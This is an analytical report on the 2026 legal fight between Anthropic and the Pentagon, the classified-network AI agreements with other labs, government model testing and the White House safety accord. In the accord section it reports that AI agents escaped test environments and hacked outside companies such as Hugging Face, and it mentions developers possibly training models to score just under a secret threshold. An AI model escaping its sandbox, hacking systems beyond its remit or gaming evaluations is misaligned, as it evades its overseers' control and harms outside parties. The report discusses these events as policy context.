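The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. The 2018 law uses "any person", which is broader than the 2010 law's "an adversary", and "manipulate", which is more neutral than "subvert". A judge could consistently decide that Anthropic met the 2018 definition but not the 2010 one.

But the majority reads "manipulate" broadly. Every lab trains its model to do some things and not others, so by this definition they all manipulate their products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would count as a risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider if it threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills. The law still requires the secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security, but if judges defer heavily to him on that too, little will limit his power to exclude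 companies.

The disagreement about speech is harder to attribute to differences in wording, since both courts were applying the same First Amendment. The evidence on motive is mixed. On February 24, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation only if Anthropic rejected the contract term, and he imposed it after Anthropic refused, which supports the majority. But he could have ended the contract when negotiations failed, as Anthropic had offered to help him do. A ban covering civilian agencies and a boycott by companies with no relevant military work are difficult to explain without some wish to punish, which supports Lin.

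Both courts could be partly right, because they were judging different things. Lin considered the whole campaign, including Trump's ban and the boycott, while the appeals court considered only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Hegseth might have excluded Anthropic because of the contract and gone further because of the criticism. The rulings still partly conflict, because Lin also found that the formal designation under section 3252 was retaliation, and Hegseth had issued it on the same day as the one the majority upheld.

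The judges also treated Hegseth's determination in opposite ways. Lin saw the speed and certainty of his decision as evidence that the official reasons were a pretext. In Washington, the majority excused the missing procedures because a chance to respond "would not have affected" his decision, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reasoning, an official owes a company less of a hearing if he has already made up his mind.

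On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority's reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor", that Hegseth had bypassed the law's protections, and that the judges had ignored straightforward evidence of retaliation. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed supporting briefs a week later, as Foretek reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026).

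On November 18 the government urged the D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic's petition for rehearing, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Courts rarely grant such petitions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent, the conflict with the California ruling and the novelty of the issues. Anthropic could also ask the Supreme Court to review the case.

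### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

In its California case, Anthropic forecast that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government offered nothing to rebut this. But the forecast assumed that all the measures would take effect, and Lin suspended most of them 27 days after Trump's and Hegseth's posts. Outsiders can't check how much business Anthropic lost.

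Some of the damage is better documented. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Four technology trade associations told Lin that their members' contracts had been terminated and partnerships frozen. Civilian agencies began dropping Claude on February 27, and Lin's injunction allowed them to return from March 26.

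The surviving designation is much narrower than what Hegseth first announced. A defense contractor can't use Claude in its work for the Pentagon but may use it elsewhere. But the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that contractors may have to identify and report where they use Anthropic's products, and that whether the ban covers their administrative work will depend on the case. Some contractors will surely find it easier to use a different model throughout the company, so Anthropic could lose business that the ban doesn't cover.

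The Pentagon still used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. This didn't break the ban, because Trump's order allowed a six-month phase-out. The Pentagon could also reasonably argue that removing software during a war would be more dangerous than keeping it for a few months. Still, it is odd for the Pentagon to rely in combat on a supplier it had just described as an urgent threat.

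Officials were even more interested in Anthropic's next model, Mythos, which the company announced in April and which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Within weeks, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on it, and news reports cited by Lin indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" and that the government as a whole was handling it. By November he was saying only that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refused to do.

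Investors weren't put off either. Anthropic listed on November 19 at $83 a share and closed its first day at $97.17, up 17 percent. The next morning, Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. The shares traded at around $87.63 before the market opened that day, but they had already fallen well below the first day's high of $115.10, so it is hard to tell whether his remarks had any effect. Stephen Bannon, a former Trump adviser, complained that Michael had picked the wrong day for the interview.

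### The price of refusing

Anthropic stood to lose "multiple billions" of dollars, at least a thousand times the roughly $2 million the Pentagon had committed under their 2025 agreement. A penalty of that size could hold a state-centered bloc together.

The penalty was large because it extended to Anthropic's other customers and suppliers. If the government had enforced Hegseth's post literally, Amazon would have had to choose between its investment in Anthropic and its cloud business with the Pentagon. The government has since admitted that Hegseth had no authority to order such a boycott, but almost a month passed before a court blocked it, and during that time law firms were advising contractors to reconsider their ties to Anthropic.

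Anthropic survived because a judge acted quickly, it earned most of its money outside the defense sector, and it had a new model that the government wanted. A smaller lab might have none of these advantages. It could win in court after six months but already be out of business, or it could lose the defense contractors that made up most of its customers. Anthropic's experience therefore shows that a rich lab can refuse the government, but it also gives poorer labs good reason not to.

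Lin believed the government was partly trying to frighten other companies. She wrote that it had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic, and that the audience was presumably other AI companies and defense contractors. The trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in the Washington case, but only in their personal capacities. These are signs of fear, but they don't prove that fear led another lab to change its terms. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break, before the government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

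The two rulings have different implications for other labs. If Lin is right, a lab can refuse a use and publicly explain why, and the Pentagon can lawfully do no more than stop buying from it. Under the Washington ruling, the Pentagon can exclude a lab for its restrictions alone and stop its contractors from using the lab's models in defense work. Keeping quiet wouldn't help the lab, because the majority held that Anthropic was excluded over the contract, not its criticism.

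The Washington ruling also gives labs that want to keep their defense business a reason to write their limits into contracts but not train them into their models, where they would actually prevent the prohibited use. Katsas emphasized that Anthropic was able to enforce its contract terms "through model training". A contract clause alone is less threatening to the Pentagon because the lab can rarely detect a breach.

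## The 2026 agreements for classified networks

While Anthropic was arguing with the Pentagon, the other three labs agreed to supply models for classified work. Until then, Claude had been the only AI service the Pentagon allowed for this work, according to heise's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*. By May 1, 2026, eight companies had agreements, all with some version of the "lawful use" wording that Anthropic had rejected. The two agreements with known terms, OpenAI's and Google's, differ mainly in who controls a model's safety filters once the military is using it.

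### Four announcements in ten weeks

xAI went first. News of its agreement to put Grok on classified systems came out on February 23, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, according to an Axios report that Warren (2026) cites in a letter to Hegseth.

OpenAI followed on February 27, the day of the deadline, by signing an amendment to its 2025 prototype agreement. Before the deadline passed, Altman had said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's "red lines" on military use, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). OpenAI published its own account of the deal on February 28, and Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed".

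Google amended its existing Pentagon contract on April 27, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The amendment gives the Pentagon access to Google's models through an API, an interface that lets the military's own software send requests to them.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Noury reported that all seven were for "lawful operational use" at Impact Levels 6 and 7 and that the Pentagon disclosed no financial terms. The Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense.

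The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* calls all eight "leading frontier artificial intelligence companies", which is a loose use of the term. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker; Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle were included largely as cloud companies; and Reflection had not released a model. It is also unclear whether OpenAI, Google and xAI signed anything new for the May announcement or the Pentagon was announcing their existing deals again.

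### What each company agreed to

In this table, "undisclosed" marks terms with no public account.

| Company | Permitted use | Stated red lines | Who enforces them | Embedded engineers | Oversight clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | Mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, high-stakes automated decisions | OpenAI, through its own safety filters, its staff and its right to terminate | Yes, including at combatant commands | Exists, but the government redacted all of it |
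| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | Domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Apparently nobody, since Google has no veto and must adjust its filters on request | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| SpaceX (xAI) | "All lawful use" | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services | "Lawful operational use" | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
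| Oracle | "Lawful use" | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

OpenAI's terms are better documented than Google's. OpenAI published part of its contract, and The Intercept obtained more of it through its lawsuit. The account of Google's terms comes from The Information, a technology news site, which relied on one person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Google didn't dispute the terms in its statement to Reuters.

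The Intercept found an oversight section only in OpenAI's documents, but this is weak evidence that the other labs' agreements lack one. In September, it was still waiting for the government to release the agreements that put Google's and xAI's models on classified networks. The Google and xAI documents it did have covered other stages of the work, so an oversight clause could easily be in the ones it hadn't received.

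On the available evidence, Google's terms are "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence told Nolan. If Gemini's filters block a lawful request, Google has to change them, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Google's passage on autonomous weapons is broader in one respect, since it expressly covers target selection, but lawyers doubt that it binds the Pentagon.

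OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab. Google still got looser terms two months later, either because the Pentagon didn't offer it OpenAI's terms or because Google didn't press for them. Google said it was proud to join a "broad consortium" of labs and cloud companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The companies have separate agreements, not the joint undertaking that "consortium" suggests, and at least two of those agreements differ on an important point.

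### OpenAI's restrictions

OpenAI's summary of its red lines is stricter than the contract language it published. The summary rules out any use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract permits "all lawful purposes" and forbids the model from independently directing such weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Warren points out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. If the Pentagon decided that a weapon needed no human control, this contract clause wouldn't stop OpenAI's model from directing it.

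OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits by rewriting them. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 when it requires testing of autonomous systems, but its sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date.

OpenAI's other answer is that the military can reach its models only through the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. A Google DeepMind researcher similarly told Nolan that today's large language models are too big and slow to run on a drone. This is a real obstacle, but a cloud model can still help choose targets for a weapon that other software steers. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Claude for "target identification" in Iran.

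OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened the deal's limits on surveillance after OpenAI announced it. The original clause barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", which seemed to allow monitoring under some constraint. On March 2, they added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" and specified that this covers personal data bought from commercial sources, the gap in the law that had worried Amodei. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

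The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow incidental collection, in which an agency gathers information about Americans while looking for something else. Even so, within three days of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI got a written limit on surveillance, one of the two subjects Anthropic and the Pentagon had disputed. The Pentagon was evidently willing to accept some contractual limit on surveillance, so the subject itself can't have been the only obstacle in its talks with Anthropic.

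The enforcement arrangements are even harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. OpenAI says it runs the safety software itself and can update the classifiers that screen requests and answers. Anthropic had no such control over Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. Yet the appeals court that upheld Anthropic's exclusion considered it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. If OpenAI has described its deal accurately, it has at least as much power to alter its product as Anthropic had.

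The Pentagon presumably tolerates OpenAI's control because the company has accepted "all lawful purposes" and is unlikely to block anything the Pentagon considers legal. That makes the control a weaker check than it sounds. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but this wouldn't cover a use that the contract permits.

### Engineers and redactions

The February 27 amendment provides for OpenAI to place engineers with the military to help government employees set up and use the system. The engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations in a particular region or field.

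OpenAI lists these engineers among its safeguards. Someone who works beside military planners would learn more about how they use the model than a manager in San Francisco could, and might notice a breach. But according to The Intercept, the amendment assigns the engineers to help the customer. They would also need security clearances, so they couldn't freely tell the public or most of their colleagues what they had seen.

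The "System Oversight" section might resolve this, but the government redacted all of its text. It could describe how OpenAI monitors the Pentagon's use, how the Pentagon monitors the model, or who decides when they disagree. Outsiders can't tell from the heading whether the section gives OpenAI any power.

### The "minimal refusal rates" text

The Pentagon also released a contract text labeled version P00003 that called for "OpenAI Mission Models". The Intercept reported that the text defined these as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI appears to have agreed to an expanded P00003 in a separate document that both sides signed on February 6.

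OpenAI denies ever accepting the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed it in a draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said the phrase did not appear "in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI", which leaves open whether it appeared in an earlier one.

The government hasn't made these denials easy to check. Its lawyer withdrew his confirmation that the text was final, then promised the correct document but gave no firm date. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, offered The Intercept a full explanation and then stopped answering. The February 27 amendment has the same heading about mission models, but everything beneath it is blacked out.

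OpenAI's account may well be right. It is specific, the Pentagon supports it, and a records office could easily confuse two drafts with the same version number. If the account is right, OpenAI made the Pentagon withdraw a term it wanted, which would be good evidence that a lab can still bargain. The main reason for doubt is the signed document of February 6.

Either way, someone at the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses requests, and there are ordinary reasons to want one. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help rank targets for drone strikes, it declined, and a model that refused such requests would be of little use to a military planner. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". A model could refuse very few requests and still refuse those that cross OpenAI's red lines, but the quoted definition doesn't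 require this.

### Protests and support for Anthropic

OpenAI's deal provoked a stronger reaction than Google's. Nolan reported that employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologized for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic," and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The backlash probably contributed to the new surveillance wording, which came two days after OpenAI published its account of the deal, but OpenAI presents the change as a clarification of something the Pentagon had already accepted.

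Google's employees had less success. More than 560 had signed an open letter by the time news of the deal broke, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. A DeepMind researcher later told Nolan that the letter had about a thousand signatures, roughly a quarter of the number that opposed Project Maven in 2018. Google told staff it "proudly" works with the military. The researcher said many colleagues still didn't know about the deal because management had never clearly told them it was negotiating one.

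A former employee who had resigned over Project Maven gave Nolan two reasons for the difference. Layoffs have made technology workers easier to ignore, and after the Maven protests Google closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that had helped staff organize. The DeepMind researcher hoped, for now, that staff might at least get management to commit to more transparency.

Anthropic's rivals gave it some support, as did the employees who backed it in court. OpenAI said publicly that the government should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that it had told officials so. It also asked the Pentagon to try to settle the dispute. Microsoft gave more practical help. It announced that its lawyers had studied the designation and that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense (Fortune, 2026).

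The rivals still took the work. OpenAI said it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the labs, and that its terms might give others a way to sign. It may have been sincere, but each lab that signed helped remove Anthropic's strongest bargaining advantage, which was that the Pentagon had no other model cleared for classified work.

### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon needed more than seven months to stop using Claude, though Hegseth had given it six. Most of the difficulty came from Claude being built into the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence and other data, which Palantir runs.

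Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on March 17 that it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic products in use for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some units acted sooner; a Marine colonel said on March 20 that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements in June.

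Replacing Claude involved more than connecting a different model. Scientific American explains that staff had to remove Claude from each system separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could handle classified data. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, said even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon can take months. Users had also grown used to Claude's mistakes, and having to learn the different kinds a new model makes may have been the riskiest part of the change during a war.

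On September 10, Emil Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of the work and would finish by the end of the month, Vincent reported. He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago". On October 5, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's reprint of the BBC report. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* carried the same statement.

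The Pentagon therefore missed Hegseth's deadline by up to 39 days. It is unclear whether it met Michael's, because the statement gave no completion date. Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence work and operations against Iran. They also said Claude was embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim that the Maven work had moved long before. Perhaps Palantir had switched all but a few users, but neither side has explained the discrepancy.

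The Pentagon may also have kept some access to Anthropic's models. In his November answer on CNBC, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, Michael ruled out only certain uses, whereas the October statement made no exceptions.

Michael said that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He had led the talks that failed, so he had a strong motive to say this, but his remarks at least show that OpenAI's and xAI's models were already in use on the platform where Claude had been hardest to replace.

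### Many suppliers, or pressure on Anthropic

The Pentagon says it signed with eight companies to avoid depending on any one of them. Michael called its earlier reliance on a single model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", since any lab can fall behind its competitors. The slow migration supports his view, because the Pentagon needs seven months to replace a supplier and so should have another one ready.

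Warren suspects the Pentagon had a second motive for its talks with other suppliers, which was to put pressure on Anthropic. Her July 6 letter quotes a New York Times report that Pentagon officials hoped the new deals would "push Anthropic to drop its reservations" about the "any lawful use" standard.

The Pentagon may have had both motives. If it had wanted only variety, it would have had good reason to keep Claude for the many tasks Anthropic was willing to support, especially since, as Michael said, the leading model changes every month. And it wouldn't have needed Oracle or Reflection just to frighten Anthropic. The White House, at least, seemed open to Anthropic's return. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Amodei on April 17, and Trump then told CNBC that a deal was "possible", according to Noury. If officials expected the May agreements to bring Anthropic back on the Pentagon's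 terms, they were wrong. More than six months later, Michael was still citing its restrictions as the reason for excluding it.

Whatever their purpose, the agreements strengthen the Pentagon's position. If OpenAI objected to some use, the Pentagon could now move the work to another model it had already approved, presumably much faster than it replaced Claude.

Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements and whether their terms were identical. OpenAI's and Google's terms evidently differ, but outsiders can't compare the other six. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower terms than it offered Anthropic, and why it chose Reflection. She asked whether any official had discussed the Reflection award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives, though she didn't claim that one had.

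She gave Hegseth until July 20 to answer. One of her less prominent questions was whether the Pentagon had negotiated with any other AI company without reaching an agreement. Anthropic refused publicly, but another company could have refused privately, and the list of the eight that signed would not show it.

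## Safety testing agreements and the White House accord of September 2026

The labs also have testing and oversight agreements with the government that involve no purchase. Five companies let the Commerce Department test their models before release, and six signed an accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026 about how they would police themselves. Anthropic belongs to both groups, even though the Pentagon excludes it from defense work. These agreements could affect a lab's independence more than a contract does, because a lab that refuses to sell to the government still has to follow its rules.

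### Testing at the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its main job, testing frontier models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, changed little, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

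CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. The center can test these companies' models before and after public release and do related research. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

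Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities that refusals might otherwise hide. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security from several agencies. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

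NIST wants the agreements to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition" as well as the risks, so the testing also has an intelligence purpose. Pentagon buyers would presumably want to know what a model can do without its safeguards, but it's unclear whether the testers share their results with them.

CAISI has little power of its own. NIST describes the results of testing as "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no right to block a release. Congress hasn't given the center permanent legal standing, so a later administration could change or close it fairly easily.

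The dispute with Anthropic has also affected the center. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of director after four days. White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware, although he had given up his Anthropic equity to take the post. Anthropic's testing agreement nonetheless stayed in place.

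### The classified threshold

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a second kind of review. He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to create classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government can then ask the developer for up to 30 days' access before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

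The order expressly disclaims any power to license or preclear models, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). Another firm, Ropes & Gray, stresses in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) how much "institutional architecture" the administration is nevertheless building around a voluntary scheme.

Officials finished the framework by August 3 and discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House the next day. They told only the companies at the meeting what was in it, according to 高 in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. At least for now, they also exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that smaller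 labs disliked the secrecy.

The NSA has a central role. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the department that buys the labs' models and is fighting one of the labs in court also helps decide which models need a review.

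Two episodes in June cast doubt on how voluntary these agreements are. 高 reports that an order from the Commerce Department's export control bureau forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners whom officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that once the White House decides a model is a national security risk, the developer cannot realistically refuse. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria and questioned the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic.

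Ji is probably right. A lab that has seen officials take a competitor's product off the market has good reason to volunteer for a 30-day review. But the episodes also show that accepting the Pentagon's terms gives a lab little protection elsewhere. OpenAI agreed to the "all lawful purposes" terms in February, yet four months later officials were choosing the first customers for its new model.

### What the accord commits the labs to

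The one-page accord is titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the signatories were Trump, Amodei for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, didn't sign.

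Each company promises four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It must ensure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
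3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal and external reviewers and makes sure the company acts on them.

The clause about hacking was a response to break-ins by AI agents. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and agents from other labs also broke into outside companies' systems.

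The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies can choose their own evaluators and don't have to publish the findings, as Business Today's *Trump’s AI push* explains. The accord also doesn't set a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An auditor who is hired by the lab and reports only to it is still better than none, because a board that has read a bad report can't easily claim ignorance later. But the public has no way to know whether the auditor found anything.

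Companies signed the Pentagon agreements separately, but six competitors signed the accord as a single document. They also promised to keep meeting to "establish standards and best practices". This coordination covers only how each company supervises its own models. They made no joint promise about which military uses to accept or how fast to develop new models.

The White House meeting on December 3 added somewhat firmer commitments. Besides the deadlines for auditors and board committees, the companies agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. In a statement reported by CNA, the White House also said that the companies and its task force had "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent AI discoveries about cryptography posed no immediate, widespread threat. The assessment may well be correct, but the six competitors look more like a bloc in endorsing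 it than in agreeing to hire auditors.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and is a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members. David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relies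 on the Wall Street Journal.

The force looks more like a committee than a regulator. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, or until about February 1, 2027 if the period began with the announcement. It is also to review how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents, and to recommend improvements agencies could make under their existing powers. Officials told the Journal that the government would still rely mainly on industry to manage risk. The administration can extend the force's work beyond 120 days or hand its functions to an agency.

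The force has produced little so far beyond the December 3 meeting, but it brings together the government's different relationships with the labs. Michael led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and still calls the company a supply-chain risk, and Hegseth signed the designations. Anthropic now has to discuss its safety controls with a body that includes both men. The published description of the force does not bar them from using those discussions to press Anthropic about its usage restrictions.

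### The labs' proposals on pace

The labs had begun discussing a slowdown before they signed the accord. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators working inside the labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, while Musk posted "Dario is right". A few days later, Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to the Indian broadcaster ETV Bharat.

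These were public statements by individual companies, and there is no known agreement among them to slow down. OpenAI made its own decisions to pause. Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump* reported that OpenAI halted training and testing of its most advanced models days before the White House meeting, after one escaped its test environment, and that it also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

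The accord includes outside evaluators, though in a looser form than Amodei wanted, and omits coordination on the pace of AI development. Trump opposed slowing down, arguing that the US would fall behind China. Clayton agreed, telling the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI openly disagreed with the president on pace, but both companies signed his accord. They gave up little by signing, since either can still slow down on its own.

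Slowing down together would be harder. Competitors who agree to hold back products can break antitrust law, even if their motives are good. The labs would therefore probably want the government's approval before making a serious agreement to slow down, and an administration that opposes a slowdown could refuse. The labs are thus freer to coordinate on matters the government supports than on those it doesn't.

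### The FTC investigation and the labs' rival policies

The FTC, which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, is investigating the same companies. On September 30, the day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency had opened an industry-wide probe covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the probe concerned AI safety and had been under way for weeks.

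The probe is good evidence against a cozy relationship in which officials protect the labs in return for their help, because a government doing that would be unlikely to investigate them all. It is much weaker evidence against a state-centered bloc. Firms can resent the government and still do what it wants, and an open investigation gives them another reason to avoid offending officials. Ferguson's position makes this more awkward, because he leads the agency investigating the labs and helps lead the task force asking for their voluntary cooperation. He may keep the two roles separate, but the labs' lawyers would surely notice that he holds both.

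The labs' lobbying is better evidence that they remain independent of one another. 高 describes four distinct positions in August. OpenAI wanted a national law to replace the states' AI laws. Anthropic wanted mandatory testing, supported letting the government block dangerous models, and opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong. Google proposed an industry-backed body under federal supervision to verify voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia campaigned against early restrictions on open-weight models, arguing that these models increase competition and help defenders find security flaws.

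These differences follow the companies' commercial interests fairly closely. Nvidia, for instance, sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model. The government exempted such models, which favored Nvidia's position, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI got the law it wanted.

### One rule for competitors, or a loss of independence

Competing labs can remain separate projects under common oversight. The more important questions are whether a lab can know the rules in advance, whether they apply equally to its competitors, and whether officials can change them for a company they dislike.

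By this standard, the accord reduces the labs' independence very little. All six made the same promises, but each chooses its own auditor and, so far, decides for itself what counts as good controls. The arrangement is arguably too loose to count as one rule. CAISI's testing reduces their independence somewhat more, because they reveal unreleased models to the government, though they still decide whether to release them.

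The classified threshold is the most worrying part. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The criteria for becoming a trusted partner aren't public either. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret, since a developer could train its model to score just below a published threshold, but that doesn't justify hiding the procedure or denying labs an independent appeal.

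The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. These centers don't depend on money from the developers and already have the necessary secure facilities. Their assessments would probably catch some technical mistakes. But the centers work under Pentagon contracts, so they would be less independent of the Pentagon, which buys from the labs, than of the labs themselves. Federal agencies would also still make the final decision.

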